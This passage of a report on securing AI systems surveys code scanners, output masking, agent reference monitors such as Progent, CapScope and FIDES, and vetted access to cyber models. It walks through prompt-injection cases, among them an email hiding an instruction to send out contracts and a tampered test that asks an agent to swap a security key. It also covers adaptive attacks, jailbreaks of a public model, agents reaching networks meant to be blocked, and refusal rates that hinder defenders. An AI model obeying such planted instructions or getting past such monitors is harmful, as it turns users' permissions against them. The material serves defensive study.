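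Recall can be far lower on other code. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire et al., 2026) tested two common scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, on working programs written by three models. It didn't test CodeShield, but CodeShield also uses Semgrep rules. On one set of tasks, the scanners flagged only 4.2 to 5.6 percent of the programs that failed a security test. On another, whose designers had picked tasks that triggered scanners, they flagged 80 to 94 percent of the insecure programs, but 39 to 52 percent of the programs they flagged were secure.

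No algorithm can work out in general what a program will do, so scanners approximate by looking for patterns. Many flaws have no pattern to find. Suppose the assistant writes a web page that displays an order when a customer enters its number, but doesn't check whether the order belongs to that customer. Every line of the code is harmless, and the flaw is the missing check. To detect it, the scanner would need rules for who may see which orders.

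A pattern can also be insecure in one program and necessary in another. One Semgrep rule flags servers that accept connections from any network address, but the specification in a third collection of tasks required this setting. Lunghi and colleagues showed models the scanner's warnings as the models wrote code and told them to put the task first. The models still removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, which typically left the application unreachable.

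Using a scanner to guide a model also makes the scanner's reports less informative. On the tasks that suited scanners, guidance significantly increased the share of working programs without scanner warnings in all 12 comparisons, but independent checks confirmed a significant gain in security in only 2.

The standard for calling a program secure is itself uncertain. Two experienced engineers independently labelled 50 of the programs "secure" or "not secure" and agreed on only 33. They differed mainly in strictness, with one calling 30 programs secure and the other 17. Chatbot raters also differ mainly in strictness. A scanner applies its rules consistently, but someone still has to judge whether the code it passes is secure enough for its purpose.

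OWASP warns that models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist, and developers who follow this advice may download malware that somebody has published under the same name. A program can check for this risk exactly by comparing every package name in the generated code with a list the company has approved.

### Correct form, wrong content

A valid output can still do harm. If a payment schema has fields for the payee and the amount, a payment to the wrong supplier fits it as well as a payment to the right one. One of Verma's chapters is titled "Valid JSON Is Not a Correct Tool Call". *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) scores whether the values are right as well as whether the output follows the schema. Small models are a particular concern because a rigid format can take up much of their limited capacity. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that their outputs may fit the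 schema but give a wrong answer.

Masking can even cause this error. Suppose the schema allows two payees, Nordic Steel and Sud Supply, and an invoice arrives from Northern Metals, which isn't on the list. The model begins with "Nor" 90 percent of the time and with "Sud" otherwise. After "Nor", it would continue to "Northern Metals" 99 percent of the time and to "Nordic Steel" 1 percent of the time. Without a mask, it would therefore name Nordic Steel in 0.9 percent of cases. The mask still allows "Nor" but leaves "Nordic Steel" as the only valid way to finish it, which raises the share to 90 percent.

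If the program had let the model write freely and then compared the finished name with the list, it would have rejected "Northern Metals" and alerted somebody. With the mask, the error instead produced a plausible payment. This doesn't contradict the proof by Nguyen and colleagues, which assumes that the schema allows the right answer. A company can reduce the risk by giving the model the list and adding a yes-or-no field before the name, so that the model can mark the supplier as unknown before it has to output a listed name.

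Free-text fields have the opposite problem of allowing too much. If the assistant's reply to a supplier goes into a field called "message", the schema accepts both a polite refusal and a cruel insult. A mask can block listed slurs, but a message can be cruel without containing any of them. Nguyen and colleagues report a preliminary experiment with prohibited words. The developer could replace the field with a choice of approved sentences, but this would remove most of what makes the assistant useful.

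Allowlists also block legitimate uses. If only approved links work, the employee can't open a delivery company's tracking page until somebody adds the company to the list, and the same happens whenever a supplier moves its website. *Trust No AI* (2024) reports that Amazon's business assistant stopped displaying links altogether, including useful ones, after researchers found that it could leak data through them. A less drastic option is to show an unapproved address as plain text, which the employee can inspect and copy. That prevents automatic leaks, but the employee has to judge the address, and a harmless-looking one may still contain private data.

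Companies will be tempted to approve more destinations to save employees some trouble, but each one gives the attacker another server that might forward a request, as one did in EchoLeak. Somebody therefore has to review the list regularly, including destinations that were safe when approved, because a service's owner can add a forwarding feature later without telling anyone.

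## Fixed rules on what an agent may do

Reviewing a company's list of approved destinations closes only one route of attack. An agent may also have tools that send mail, pay bills or delete files, and it uses them with its user's permissions even when it is following a planted instruction.

Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, call prompt injection in an agent a *confused deputy* problem, in which an outsider gets a program to use its legitimate authority for the outsider's purposes. The instruction may look harmless. "Forward last month's invoices to this address" is a normal request from the employee but an attack if it comes from a stranger's email. Whether it is an attack depends on who has the right to ask, so prompt injection in an agent is a question of *authorisation*. A program can often answer that question without judging the text, if it has a record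 of where the instruction came from or of what the user's task requires.

### Reference monitors and Biba's rule

The structured defences for agents build on two ideas from the 1970s, as Narisetty and colleagues show. The first is the *reference monitor*, which J. P. Anderson described in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. It is a monitor that compares every access with a policy, and it has to meet three requirements:

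- *Always invoked.* Every action the assistant can take must pass through the monitor.
- *Tamperproof.* Neither the model nor anything it reads can change the monitor or its rules, so the rules have to be stored outside the model's context.
- *Small enough to verify.* People can examine the whole program and convince themselves that it enforces the rules. A second language model that judges each action fails this requirement.

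The theorem on exact monitors also assumes the first requirement, since a monitor can't stop an action that never passes through it. This requirement is easy to violate by accident. In 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic reached external networks that the companies had meant to block, according to the Press Trust of India and Anadolu Agency.

A monitor also needs a rule to enforce. In 1977, K. J. Biba proposed a rule for protecting *integrity*, which means keeping untrustworthy sources from corrupting trusted data or actions. A program that reads data from a less trusted source drops to that source's trust level, and a program may not change anything above its own level. Once the mail assistant has read a newsletter, it is only as trustworthy as the newsletter, so it may no longer send mail. A trusted person can lift the restriction for a particular action, for instance by looking at the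 draft and pressing "send".

This is more lenient than the trust levels in the 2023 argument, which would have stopped the assistant from reading the newsletter. But an assistant that can't send anything after opening one outside email is still nearly useless. Two systems from 2025, Progent and FIDES, avoid this problem. Progent limits the agent to the actions its current task needs, without tracking where data came from. FIDES keeps Biba's rule but hides untrusted text from the model that chooses the actions.

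### Progent's rules on tool calls

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, put a reference monitor between the agent and its tools. Its policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to one tool when the arguments meet certain conditions. Suppose Alice asks the assistant to summarise her 20 latest emails and post the summary to her own account on Slack, a workplace chat service. In Progent's notation, the policy might be:

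```
allow  read_emails     when { recent == 20 }
allow  send_slack_msg  when { to == "alice" }
forbid send_money      when { 500 < amount }, fallback request user inspection
```

The monitor applies the "forbid" rules for a tool first, then the "allow" rules, and blocks any call that no rule allows. The third rule therefore matters only if another rule permits payments. After blocking a call, the monitor can end the run, ask the user, or return an error message so the agent can continue with the rest of the task. If one of the 20 emails leads the agent to try to forward the inbox to a stranger, the monitor blocks the call because no rule mentions `send_email`.

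A language model writes these rules because people don't want to write them for every request. It receives Alice's request and the list of tools, but no outside text. This works well when the request specifies what the agent has to do, but many requests don't. In an example from the paper, the user asks the agent to do the tasks in an email titled "TODOs for the week". The initial rules can allow only the search for that email. The email includes a request for a summary on Slack, so the agent needs more permissions, and the model that proposes them has now read text that an attacker could have written.

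Progent therefore treats the new policy as a proposal. Let $A(P)$ be the set of all calls that policy $P$ allows. The new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P),$$

which means that it allows nothing the old one blocked. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. To tell the two apart, Progent uses an *SMT solver*, a program that works out whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver looks for a call that the new policy allows and the old one blocks. If the limit on payments rises from 500 to 800 euros, a payment of 600 is such a call. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can therefore only shrink, whatever the rule-writing model has read.

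Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. Researchers plant instructions in the data that the agent's tools return, then record whether the agent completes the user's task and whether it carries out the attacker's. With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent.

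That result barely tests the guarantee, though, because the researchers simulated a careless user by approving every expansion automatically, so the solver's check never prevented anything. The 1.0 percent mostly reflects how sensibly GPT-4o wrote the rules, even after reading planted instructions. When the researchers kept the first policy for the whole task, attack success was 2.5 percent. It fell to zero when a security-conscious person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. Only 6 percent of updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have had fairly little to do.

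Progent also reduced successful attacks on a model that resists injection by itself. Against Claude Sonnet 4, 6.8 percent of the attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5 percent with it.

Shi and colleagues left out two of AgentDojo's attacks, in which planted text recommends one legitimate hotel over another. The user asked the agent to book a hotel, so a rule that allows the booking also allows the attacker's choice. They argue that an attacker who controls the hotel listing could falsify it without any injection. That is a fair reason to exclude these attacks from the test, but the user still ends up in the hotel the attacker chose.

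### Different permissions for different agents

A single policy for the whole task can also be too coarse. Bouras and colleagues describe a developer who asks a coding agent to repair failing tests. The agent has one sub-agent run the tests and another edit the code. An attacker has altered a test so that it prints an official-looking request to replace a security key in the code with one the attacker holds. The task requires editing source files, so a task-wide policy would probably permit the change.

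Their system, CapScope, gives each sub-agent its own permissions. The sub-agent that runs the tests reads the notice but can't edit source files. Another sub-agent can edit them but hasn't read the notice. A model proposes the maximum permissions for the whole task based on the developer's request and the project's file names, and the program freezes them before any agent opens a file. In 75 runs with CapScope, the agents carried out the attacker's action 3 times, compared with 33 to 47 times under three less restrictive arrangements. They completed 68 of the 75 repairs, compared with 68 to 72 under the other arrangements. The runs covered only five repair tasks, all in Python, so it is unclear how well the results carry over to larger projects.

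CapScope checks which command an agent runs, but not everything the command does. For example, running a project's tests runs the project's code, which an attacker may have changed. Bouras and colleagues therefore say that developers still need a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what programs can access.

### FIDES's labels on data

FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft present in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attaches two labels to every piece of data. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", and the confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that such labels describe the data's security properties for as long as the data remain in a system.

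When the program combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who could read both may read it. If Alice, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and David another, then

$$\{A, B, C\} \cap \{B, C, D\} = \{B, C\},$$

so only Ben and Carla may read a text based on both.

The program then checks two policies before each tool call. Untrusted data may not cause a *consequential* action, such as a payment, and information may go only to people on its list of readers. The second policy limits what an attacker gains from an injection by keeping confidential data from outsiders, though it can't stop the injection from steering the agent.

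Suppose the employee asks the mail assistant to summarise her two latest emails and send the summary to her manager. The first email is from the manager. The second is from a supplier, is copied to the manager, and contains a hidden instruction to send the company's contracts to the supplier.

| Data | Integrity | Who may read it | What the planning model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee's request | Trusted | Anyone | The full text |
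| Manager's email | Untrusted | Employee, manager | A placeholder |
| Supplier's email | Untrusted | Employee, manager, supplier | A placeholder |
| Summary of both | Untrusted | Employee, manager | A placeholder |

If the planning model read the supplier's email, everything it did afterwards would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore stores the text of both emails in memory and gives the planning model only names for them, such as `#read_emails_0`. The planning model calls a second, isolated model to summarise the emails. This second model reads the hidden instruction but has no tools, and FIDES stores its summary in memory under a name too. The planning model then calls `send_message` with the manager as recipient and the summary's name as the message, and the program replaces that name with the summary's text.

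The choices of tool and recipient came only from the employee's request, so the program can treat them as trusted. The message is untrusted, but a developer can allow untrusted text in the body of an email while requiring a trusted recipient. The manager is on the summary's list of readers, so the program sends the summary. The hidden instruction can still make the isolated model write a false or empty summary, but it can't add a recipient or fetch a contract.

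If the summary also covered an email that the personnel department had sent only to the employee, the program would block the mail to her manager, because only she could receive the summary. This is right if the personnel email was about her salary but a nuisance if it was about the canteen. A developer could allow such mails when the employee asked for them and no untrusted text influenced the call, assuming that she meant to share the contents.

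Some tasks require the planning model to use information from the untrusted text. If the employee wants the assistant to enter any meeting request in her calendar, the planning model must determine whether the email contains one. FIDES lets it query the isolated model for an answer that constrained generation can restrict to yes or no. The answer is untrusted, but Costa and colleagues consider it unlikely that a single bit could carry an injection, so a policy can allow the assistant to create the event based on that answer. An attacker could still put a bogus meeting in the calendar, because the date and the participants come from the email.

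### Attacks stopped and tasks completed

On AgentDojo, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent built on GPT-4o. Hiding untrusted text reduced this to 21, and having the program also enforce the policies reduced it to zero, in the sense that no attack broke the policies. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes in that last test, but Costa and colleagues examined and excluded them. Their reasons for excluding such cases included that the policy permitted the action or that the attack changed only text.

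The restrictions prevented agents from completing a large share of their legitimate work. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack. The middle column is for an ordinary agent that reads everything but must follow the same kinds of policies.

| Environment | No defence | Policies only | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
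| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

FIDES beats simple enforcement everywhere except in travel. The travel policies allow many tools to run even after the agent has read untrusted text, so hiding the text only made the tasks harder. Some failures were GPT-4o's own mistakes, such as confusing the names of stored texts. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks. Current models would probably do better, but they can't complete tasks that the policies forbid. Many banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policies are designed to prevent.

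Progent seems to block less legitimate work than FIDES. *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a competing defence, reports that Progent with GPT-4o completed 76.3 percent of tasks without attacks and 61.2 percent under attack. It put attack success at 2.2 percent, somewhat above the 1.0 percent that Progent's own researchers found. The comparison with FIDES is rough because different teams ran the tests, but the difference makes sense, since Progent lets the agent read a bill and then pay it if the rules permit payments, while FIDES treats any payment that depends on the bill's text as untrusted.

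### Attackers who know the defence

AgentDojo's attacks are fixed in advance, whereas in an *adaptive attack* the attacker designs the attack with knowledge of the defence. Narisetty and colleagues report that adaptive attacks defeated most of twelve published model-level defences, which try to detect planted instructions in a model's input or make the model ignore them.

An attacker can succeed just by trying repeatedly. Narisetty and colleagues cite adaptive tests on coding tasks in which attackers succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the last figure would be about 99 percent, so some targets were much harder than others. Even so, an attacker who can send a hundred emails has good odds.

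The structured systems have not yet faced an equally hard test. An attacker facing a classifier can keep rewording the instruction until its score falls below the threshold. Rewording doesn't affect a rule that compares a recipient with a list, so the attacker has to try something else, such as misleading the model that writes the rules, getting data mislabelled, persuading the user to approve an action, or reaching the goal through permitted actions alone. A thorough evaluation would have to try all of these, and Narisetty and colleagues point out that researchers have no standard way of doing so.

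*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest independent test so far. In it, a language model repeatedly revises a planted instruction, using only feedback on whether each version worked. Five defences had stopped nearly all fixed attacks on an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, but only Progent also stopped nearly all the revised ones. This is good evidence for rules on actions, but the simulated attacker had a small budget and no information about which defence it faced. The researchers who broke the model-level defences had full knowledge of them and far more computing power.

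Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user left the choice of action to the text, as in "do what this email asks", than when the user named the action. A user who writes "pay this bill" leaves the amount to the bill but rules out every action except a payment.

Narisetty and colleagues ran a smaller test of Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a weak open model that served as both the agent and the rule writer. Over three runs, the average attack success rate fell from 25.8 to 4.2 percent. They then tried one adaptive attack, which presented the malicious action as already approved to try to get the rule-writing model to permit it. The attack succeeded only 2.6 percent of the time.

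This result may reflect the attack more than the defence, because the gentler wording probably also made the agent less likely to obey. The averages also include the office tasks, on which no attack succeeded even without Progent. On the Slack and banking tasks alone, the three figures are about 39, 6 and 4 percent. With the defence, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2 to 27.1 percent, and the system made about 15 times as many model calls per task. The researchers say their results, which have not been peer-reviewed, don't show that Progent would withstand a stronger attack.

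### Who assigns the labels

Biba's rule works only if the labels are correct. Both FIDES and Progent treat whatever the user types as trusted, so if an employee pastes a paragraph from a web page into her request, anything an attacker wrote in it is trusted as if she had written it herself. Narisetty and colleagues add that if a developer forgets to label a source, FIDES treats data from that source as trusted.

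Costa and colleagues avoided this problem in their test by marking a type of data as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. That gave them a clear baseline, but a company has no list of the attacks it will face. Their result shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but it doesn't show how often a company would label its data correctly.

Confidentiality labels also involve guesswork. The researchers assume that an email's only readers are its sender and recipients, although one of them may have shared it more widely. They suggest that a system could upgrade a document from untrusted to trusted if a classifier finds no prompt injection in it. This would let the assistant do more, but the fixed rule would depend on a classifier that an adaptive attacker can probably fool. The researchers warn against weakening the guarantees this way.

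### Leaks through decisions

Even correct labels don't cover everything an outsider can learn. Suppose the employee tells the assistant to send the company's standard enquiry to a rival supplier if the price in a confidential contract is above 40 euros. The enquiry is public, so the program may send it to anyone. But a rival that knows about the instruction can infer from receiving the enquiry that the price is above 40 euros.

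Costa and colleagues prove that their labels can enforce *explicit secrecy*, meaning that confidential data never flow directly into something an outsider can observe. The guarantee doesn't cover what an outsider could infer from the agent's choice of actions or their timing. A stronger property, *non-interference*, would rule out inferences from the agent's actions, but the program would have to forbid nearly every action with publicly visible effects once the agent had read anything confidential. Costa and colleagues consider this too restrictive for practical use and accept the weaker guarantee, a compromise that web browsers also make.

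Narisetty and colleagues report that the paper on CaMeL, a related system, demonstrates two working leaks of this kind in CaMeL itself.

### Tasks that change along the way

AgentDojo probably understates how much legitimate work the rules block. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. A defence can score well by sticking to the first plan and ignoring every outside instruction. CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a fixed program before reading any outside data, completed none of those six tasks in the test that *DRIFT* reports.

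Real tasks often depend on instructions from third parties. A checkout page may tell the agent to log in first, and an agent that ignores the page can't buy anything. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 60 tasks that each require replanning and contain at least one helpful third-party instruction. The tasks average 33 available tools and about seven steps, compared with 20 tools and three to four steps in AgentDojo. An agent protected by Progent completed far fewer of these tasks than an unprotected agent, because choosing the right permissions is harder with more tools. The researchers considered almost all of the ten defences tested either too weak or too restrictive for real use.

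### Judging what the user wants

Choosing those permissions requires a judgement about meaning. If the employee writes "deal with the supplier's bill", someone has to decide whether that includes paying it, up to what amount and into which account. In Progent, a language model makes that decision, and the monitor enforces it without error even if the model misinterpreted the request. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes the same criticism of hand-written policies, since Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules and people make mistakes when writing them.

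On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, Progent cut the attack success rate from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools for the same task. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told them apart without already knowing which tools to trust. When they used that knowledge to write rules by hand, no attack succeeded.

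This judgement is still much narrower than deciding whether a text is harmful. The rule writer only has to work out what one user wants done, and can ask that user. But people who receive many requests for approval start accepting them without reading, which Costa and colleagues call confirmation fatigue. Even a careful employee may lack the information she needs. If the assistant asks whether it may pay 4,800 euros into a new account named in the supplier's latest email, she has to find out whether the supplier really changed banks, and the safest way is to phone someone there.

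## Restricting dangerous outputs to vetted users

Phoning the supplier works because it lets the employee check who is asking for the money, which she can't do from the email alone. Developers face the same problem with text that is useful to some people but dangerous if others get it. Such text is common in computer security. An *exploit* is code that uses a flaw in a program to do something the program's owner never allowed, such as taking over the machine. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic found that its Mythos model took only 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in Windows. An administrator could run that code to find which of a company's machines still lack the patch, but an intruder could use it to break into them.

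No classifier can tell these two people apart by reading the code, because they want the same code. A developer can also check who is asking. The 2023 argument for access control already included a proposal for user trust levels, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic introduced schemes that work roughly this way.

A short calculation shows how identity can change the right answer to an identical request. Let $q$ be the probability that the person asking is an attacker, $B$ the benefit of answering a defender, and $H$ the harm of answering an attacker. Answering does more good than harm on average if

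$$(1-q)B > qH, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad q < \frac{B}{B+H}.$$

If answering an attacker does 1,000 times as much harm as answering a legitimate user does good, the developer should answer only if $q$, the share of requests that come from attackers, is below about 0.1 percent. If one in 20 requests for an exploit from the general public comes from an attacker, the developer should refuse them all. If vetting reduces the share to one in 5,000, or 0.02 percent, the developer should answer. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

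### Who gets which model

Anthropic offers Claude Fable to everyone, but only approved users can use Claude Mythos, the same model with looser safeguards. It has widened access to Mythos in steps. In April it gave a preview to a small group of organisations that secure critical software, through Project Glasswing. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only certain US organisations could use it, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three tiers, all of which include Mythos, under the conditions in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

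OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers, Blue and Red. The public can use GPT-6 Astra with standard safeguards, which make it refuse advanced cybersecurity requests. OpenAI relaxes those safeguards only for Red customers, but says it is working on doing the same for Blue. The same restriction applies to the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some general models, but not on Astra |
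| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on Astra, specialised cybersecurity models, exploit development |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking reported flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Exploit development, authorised break-in tests |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |

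The two companies also differ in what they restrict. OpenAI trains separate models for Red customers, because removing the filters around a general model doesn't stop the model itself from refusing. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how often OpenAI's models completed requests for advanced work, such as getting past a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5 percent with standard safeguards and 2.0 percent with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, trained for Red customers, completed 95.0 percent. Blue access therefore adds almost nothing for this kind of work, though the test didn't cover the more routine defensive tasks that OpenAI recommends it for.

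### How the companies vet applicants

An individual who applies to Anthropic needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Defense Access, the applicant then describes their security work and accepts the terms. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

Red Team Access requires more evidence. A testing firm can cite, for instance, a recent credit in the public register of software flaws or a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent client reference or redacted report. Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. It reviews Specialized Access applications together with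 the US government.

Much of this vetting is structured checking, since a program can look up a registration number or an accreditation. But a genuine certificate doesn't show that its owner is honest, so a reviewer still has to judge the applicant. OpenAI also considers risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", a phrase reviewers could interpret in many ways. Reviewers have an advantage over a classifier because they make this judgement once per applicant and can spend days on it, comparing documents and asking for more if they need them.

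The organisation's security is harder to verify. Applicants for Red Team Access have to attest that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use, but the reliability of that attestation depends on the organisation.

### Following one request

Suppose the company with the mail assistant learns of a published flaw in its mail server and installs the patch. Its security engineer asks Claude Mythos for a working exploit to check that the patch works. Anthropic's rules imply roughly the following steps.

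| Step | Question | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|
| The company applies | Does the registration number match the company's name? | Structured |
| Anthropic reviews the application | Is this applicant trustworthy? | Judgement |
| The engineer signs in | Is this an approved account with a valid credential? | Structured |
| The program looks up the account's access | Which tier, if any, has the administrator assigned? | Structured |
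| A classifier examines the request | Is it in a restricted class, and does the tier cover it? | Judgement |
| Mythos answers | Does the model itself refuse? | Judgement |
| The program stores the exchange | Does the company's agreement require retention? | Structured |
| A person reviews any automatic flag | Does this look like misuse? | Judgement |

Defense Access covers "vulnerability triage and validation", while Red Team Access covers exploit development. The engineer wants an exploit to validate a patch, so the request fits both descriptions. The lookup can correctly return the company's tier, but it can't determine which tier the request needs.

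The wording also does not show who owns the mail server. Both companies allow tests only on systems that the user owns or has permission to test, and Anthropic requires in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority approves each test beforehand. An engineer who names a competitor's server breaks that promise, but the classifier may have no way to detect this.

If the model runs the test itself as an agent, fixed rules on its actions can help. OpenAI advises customers to specify which systems the agent may touch and to enforce those limits with permission settings. It also trains its models to stay within them. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newest restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, avoided services outside the approved scope in 99.93 percent of tests, compared with 94.49 percent for its predecessor, both without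 additional instructions. A rule that blocks connections to all addresses outside the approved scope doesn't depend on the model's behavior, but it can't stop the engineer from copying the exploit and running it elsewhere.

### Why the public version still needs a classifier

Someone without special access might send the same request to Fable. The account lookup shows that this person isn't allowed to receive restricted material, but determining whether an exploit for a mail server is restricted requires a judgement about the request. Blocking everything about security would be much simpler, but then Fable couldn't review code or help a small business install a patch, both of which Anthropic wants to keep available to everyone.

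Vetting users doesn't help if the classifier misses a request for an exploit. Because Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, a jailbreak of Fable's safeguards could give an unvetted user much of what Anthropic reserves for approved users. Using separate models, as OpenAI does, reduces this risk. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cybersecurity tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse, so a jailbreak of Astra wouldn't provide everything that Red customers get.

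Approved users need filtering too. In every tier, Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, the mass destruction of data and any request that states a malicious purpose. In a September letter about the programme, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it would keep blocking ransomware development whatever a user's status. It invited approved users to report wrongful blocks through a form, and it warns in its current rules that wrongful blocks will still occur. Approval for cybersecurity also leaves the biology safeguards in place, and biomedical researchers have to apply to a separate programme.

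The access scheme makes the classifier's mistakes less serious, because a professional whom the public version wrongly blocks can apply for access. This gives Anthropic more freedom to set a strict threshold for everyone else.

### Stolen accounts, logs and withdrawal

Protecting approved accounts matters as much as choosing the right people, because a thief who takes over an account receives the trust given to its owner. In the calculation above, vetting reduced the share of attackers to 0.02 percent. If thieves controlled one in 1,000 approved accounts and used them as often as the owners did, the share would rise to about 0.12 percent, and the developer should stop answering.

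OpenAI requires individual members to own a hardware key, a small device that proves the user's identity at sign-in, so a stolen password is useless by itself. Members who don't comply return to standard access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Anthropic requires the access keys that Defense Access customers use for software to expire within seven days, and it will ban all such keys from 15 December. These measures work well against strangers but much less well against an approved user who willingly shares. Both companies forbid sharing, and Anthropic suspends access in every workspace if an organisation exceeds its Red Team or Specialized user limit, but neither rule prevents an employee from pasting an answer into a message to a friend.

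The AI companies keep records partly to detect misuse. Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data, and by default people may review what is automatically flagged. This creates a privacy problem, because the records can describe a company's unrepaired weaknesses in detail. Some organisations are exempt from retention, and Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. Independent researchers get neither option by default and must also provide an identity document.

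Under its *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, OpenAI can also suspend or terminate a customer's access at its sole discretion and without a refund. The addendum requires customers to report suspected misuse immediately and to cover damages that others claim if someone uses their credentials against the rules. Anthropic may also narrow or withdraw access. Withdrawal limits further misuse but can't recall an exploit that somebody has already received, and OpenAI concedes in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

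### People the schemes leave out

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models. Vetting doesn't help all of them. An independent researcher who lives on bug bounties may need a working exploit to prove a flaw is real, but individuals can apply only for Defense Access or Daybreak Blue. Small firms can reach the higher tiers if they have the required certificates and references, but these are harder to get for a new firm that hasn't had a client yet.

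Some exclusions are unrelated to the applicant's skill or honesty. The October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company considers the legal environment an organisation works in, including the risk that someone could compel it to give up its access, and is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are sensible, but acting on them means that a private company decides which countries' defenders get the best tools.

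In response, Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders. These credits help people who can't pay for access, but they don't help those who don't qualify for it.

A more promising reply is to give people the model's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanner that runs Mythos on a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer can't ask Mythos for an exploit. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a similar arrangement in which approved partners use the model on a customer's behalf. Restricting the form of the output is a structured check that removes the most dangerous requests without anyone having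 to judge them. But a list of flaws is also useful to an attacker, who could copy an open-source program that thousands of companies run and scan it as if it were their own.

It is hard to tell how serious these exclusions are, because there are few published figures. OpenAI says that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early testing, but a percentage fall doesn't show how many defenders the classifier still stops. Neither company seems to have published how many people applied, how many it turned away, how often it wrongly refuses approved users, or how many of them it has caught misusing their access.

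### Models that anyone can download

These rules do not apply to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A user runs such a model on their own machine, so there is no account to verify or log to review, and they can undo its training to refuse harmful requests. According to The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models.

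The complaint is strongest where open models are nearly as capable as restricted ones, because a refusal then hinders defenders while barely affecting attackers. Where the restricted model is far ahead, restricting it does deprive attackers of useful capabilities. Anthropic's case for Project Glasswing was that it gave defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers had comparable models. On that view, vetting is useful only while the lead lasts, and only if defenders use the time. If open models catch up in six months and a hospital takes a year to install its patches, the hospital will be exposed for the second half of that year.
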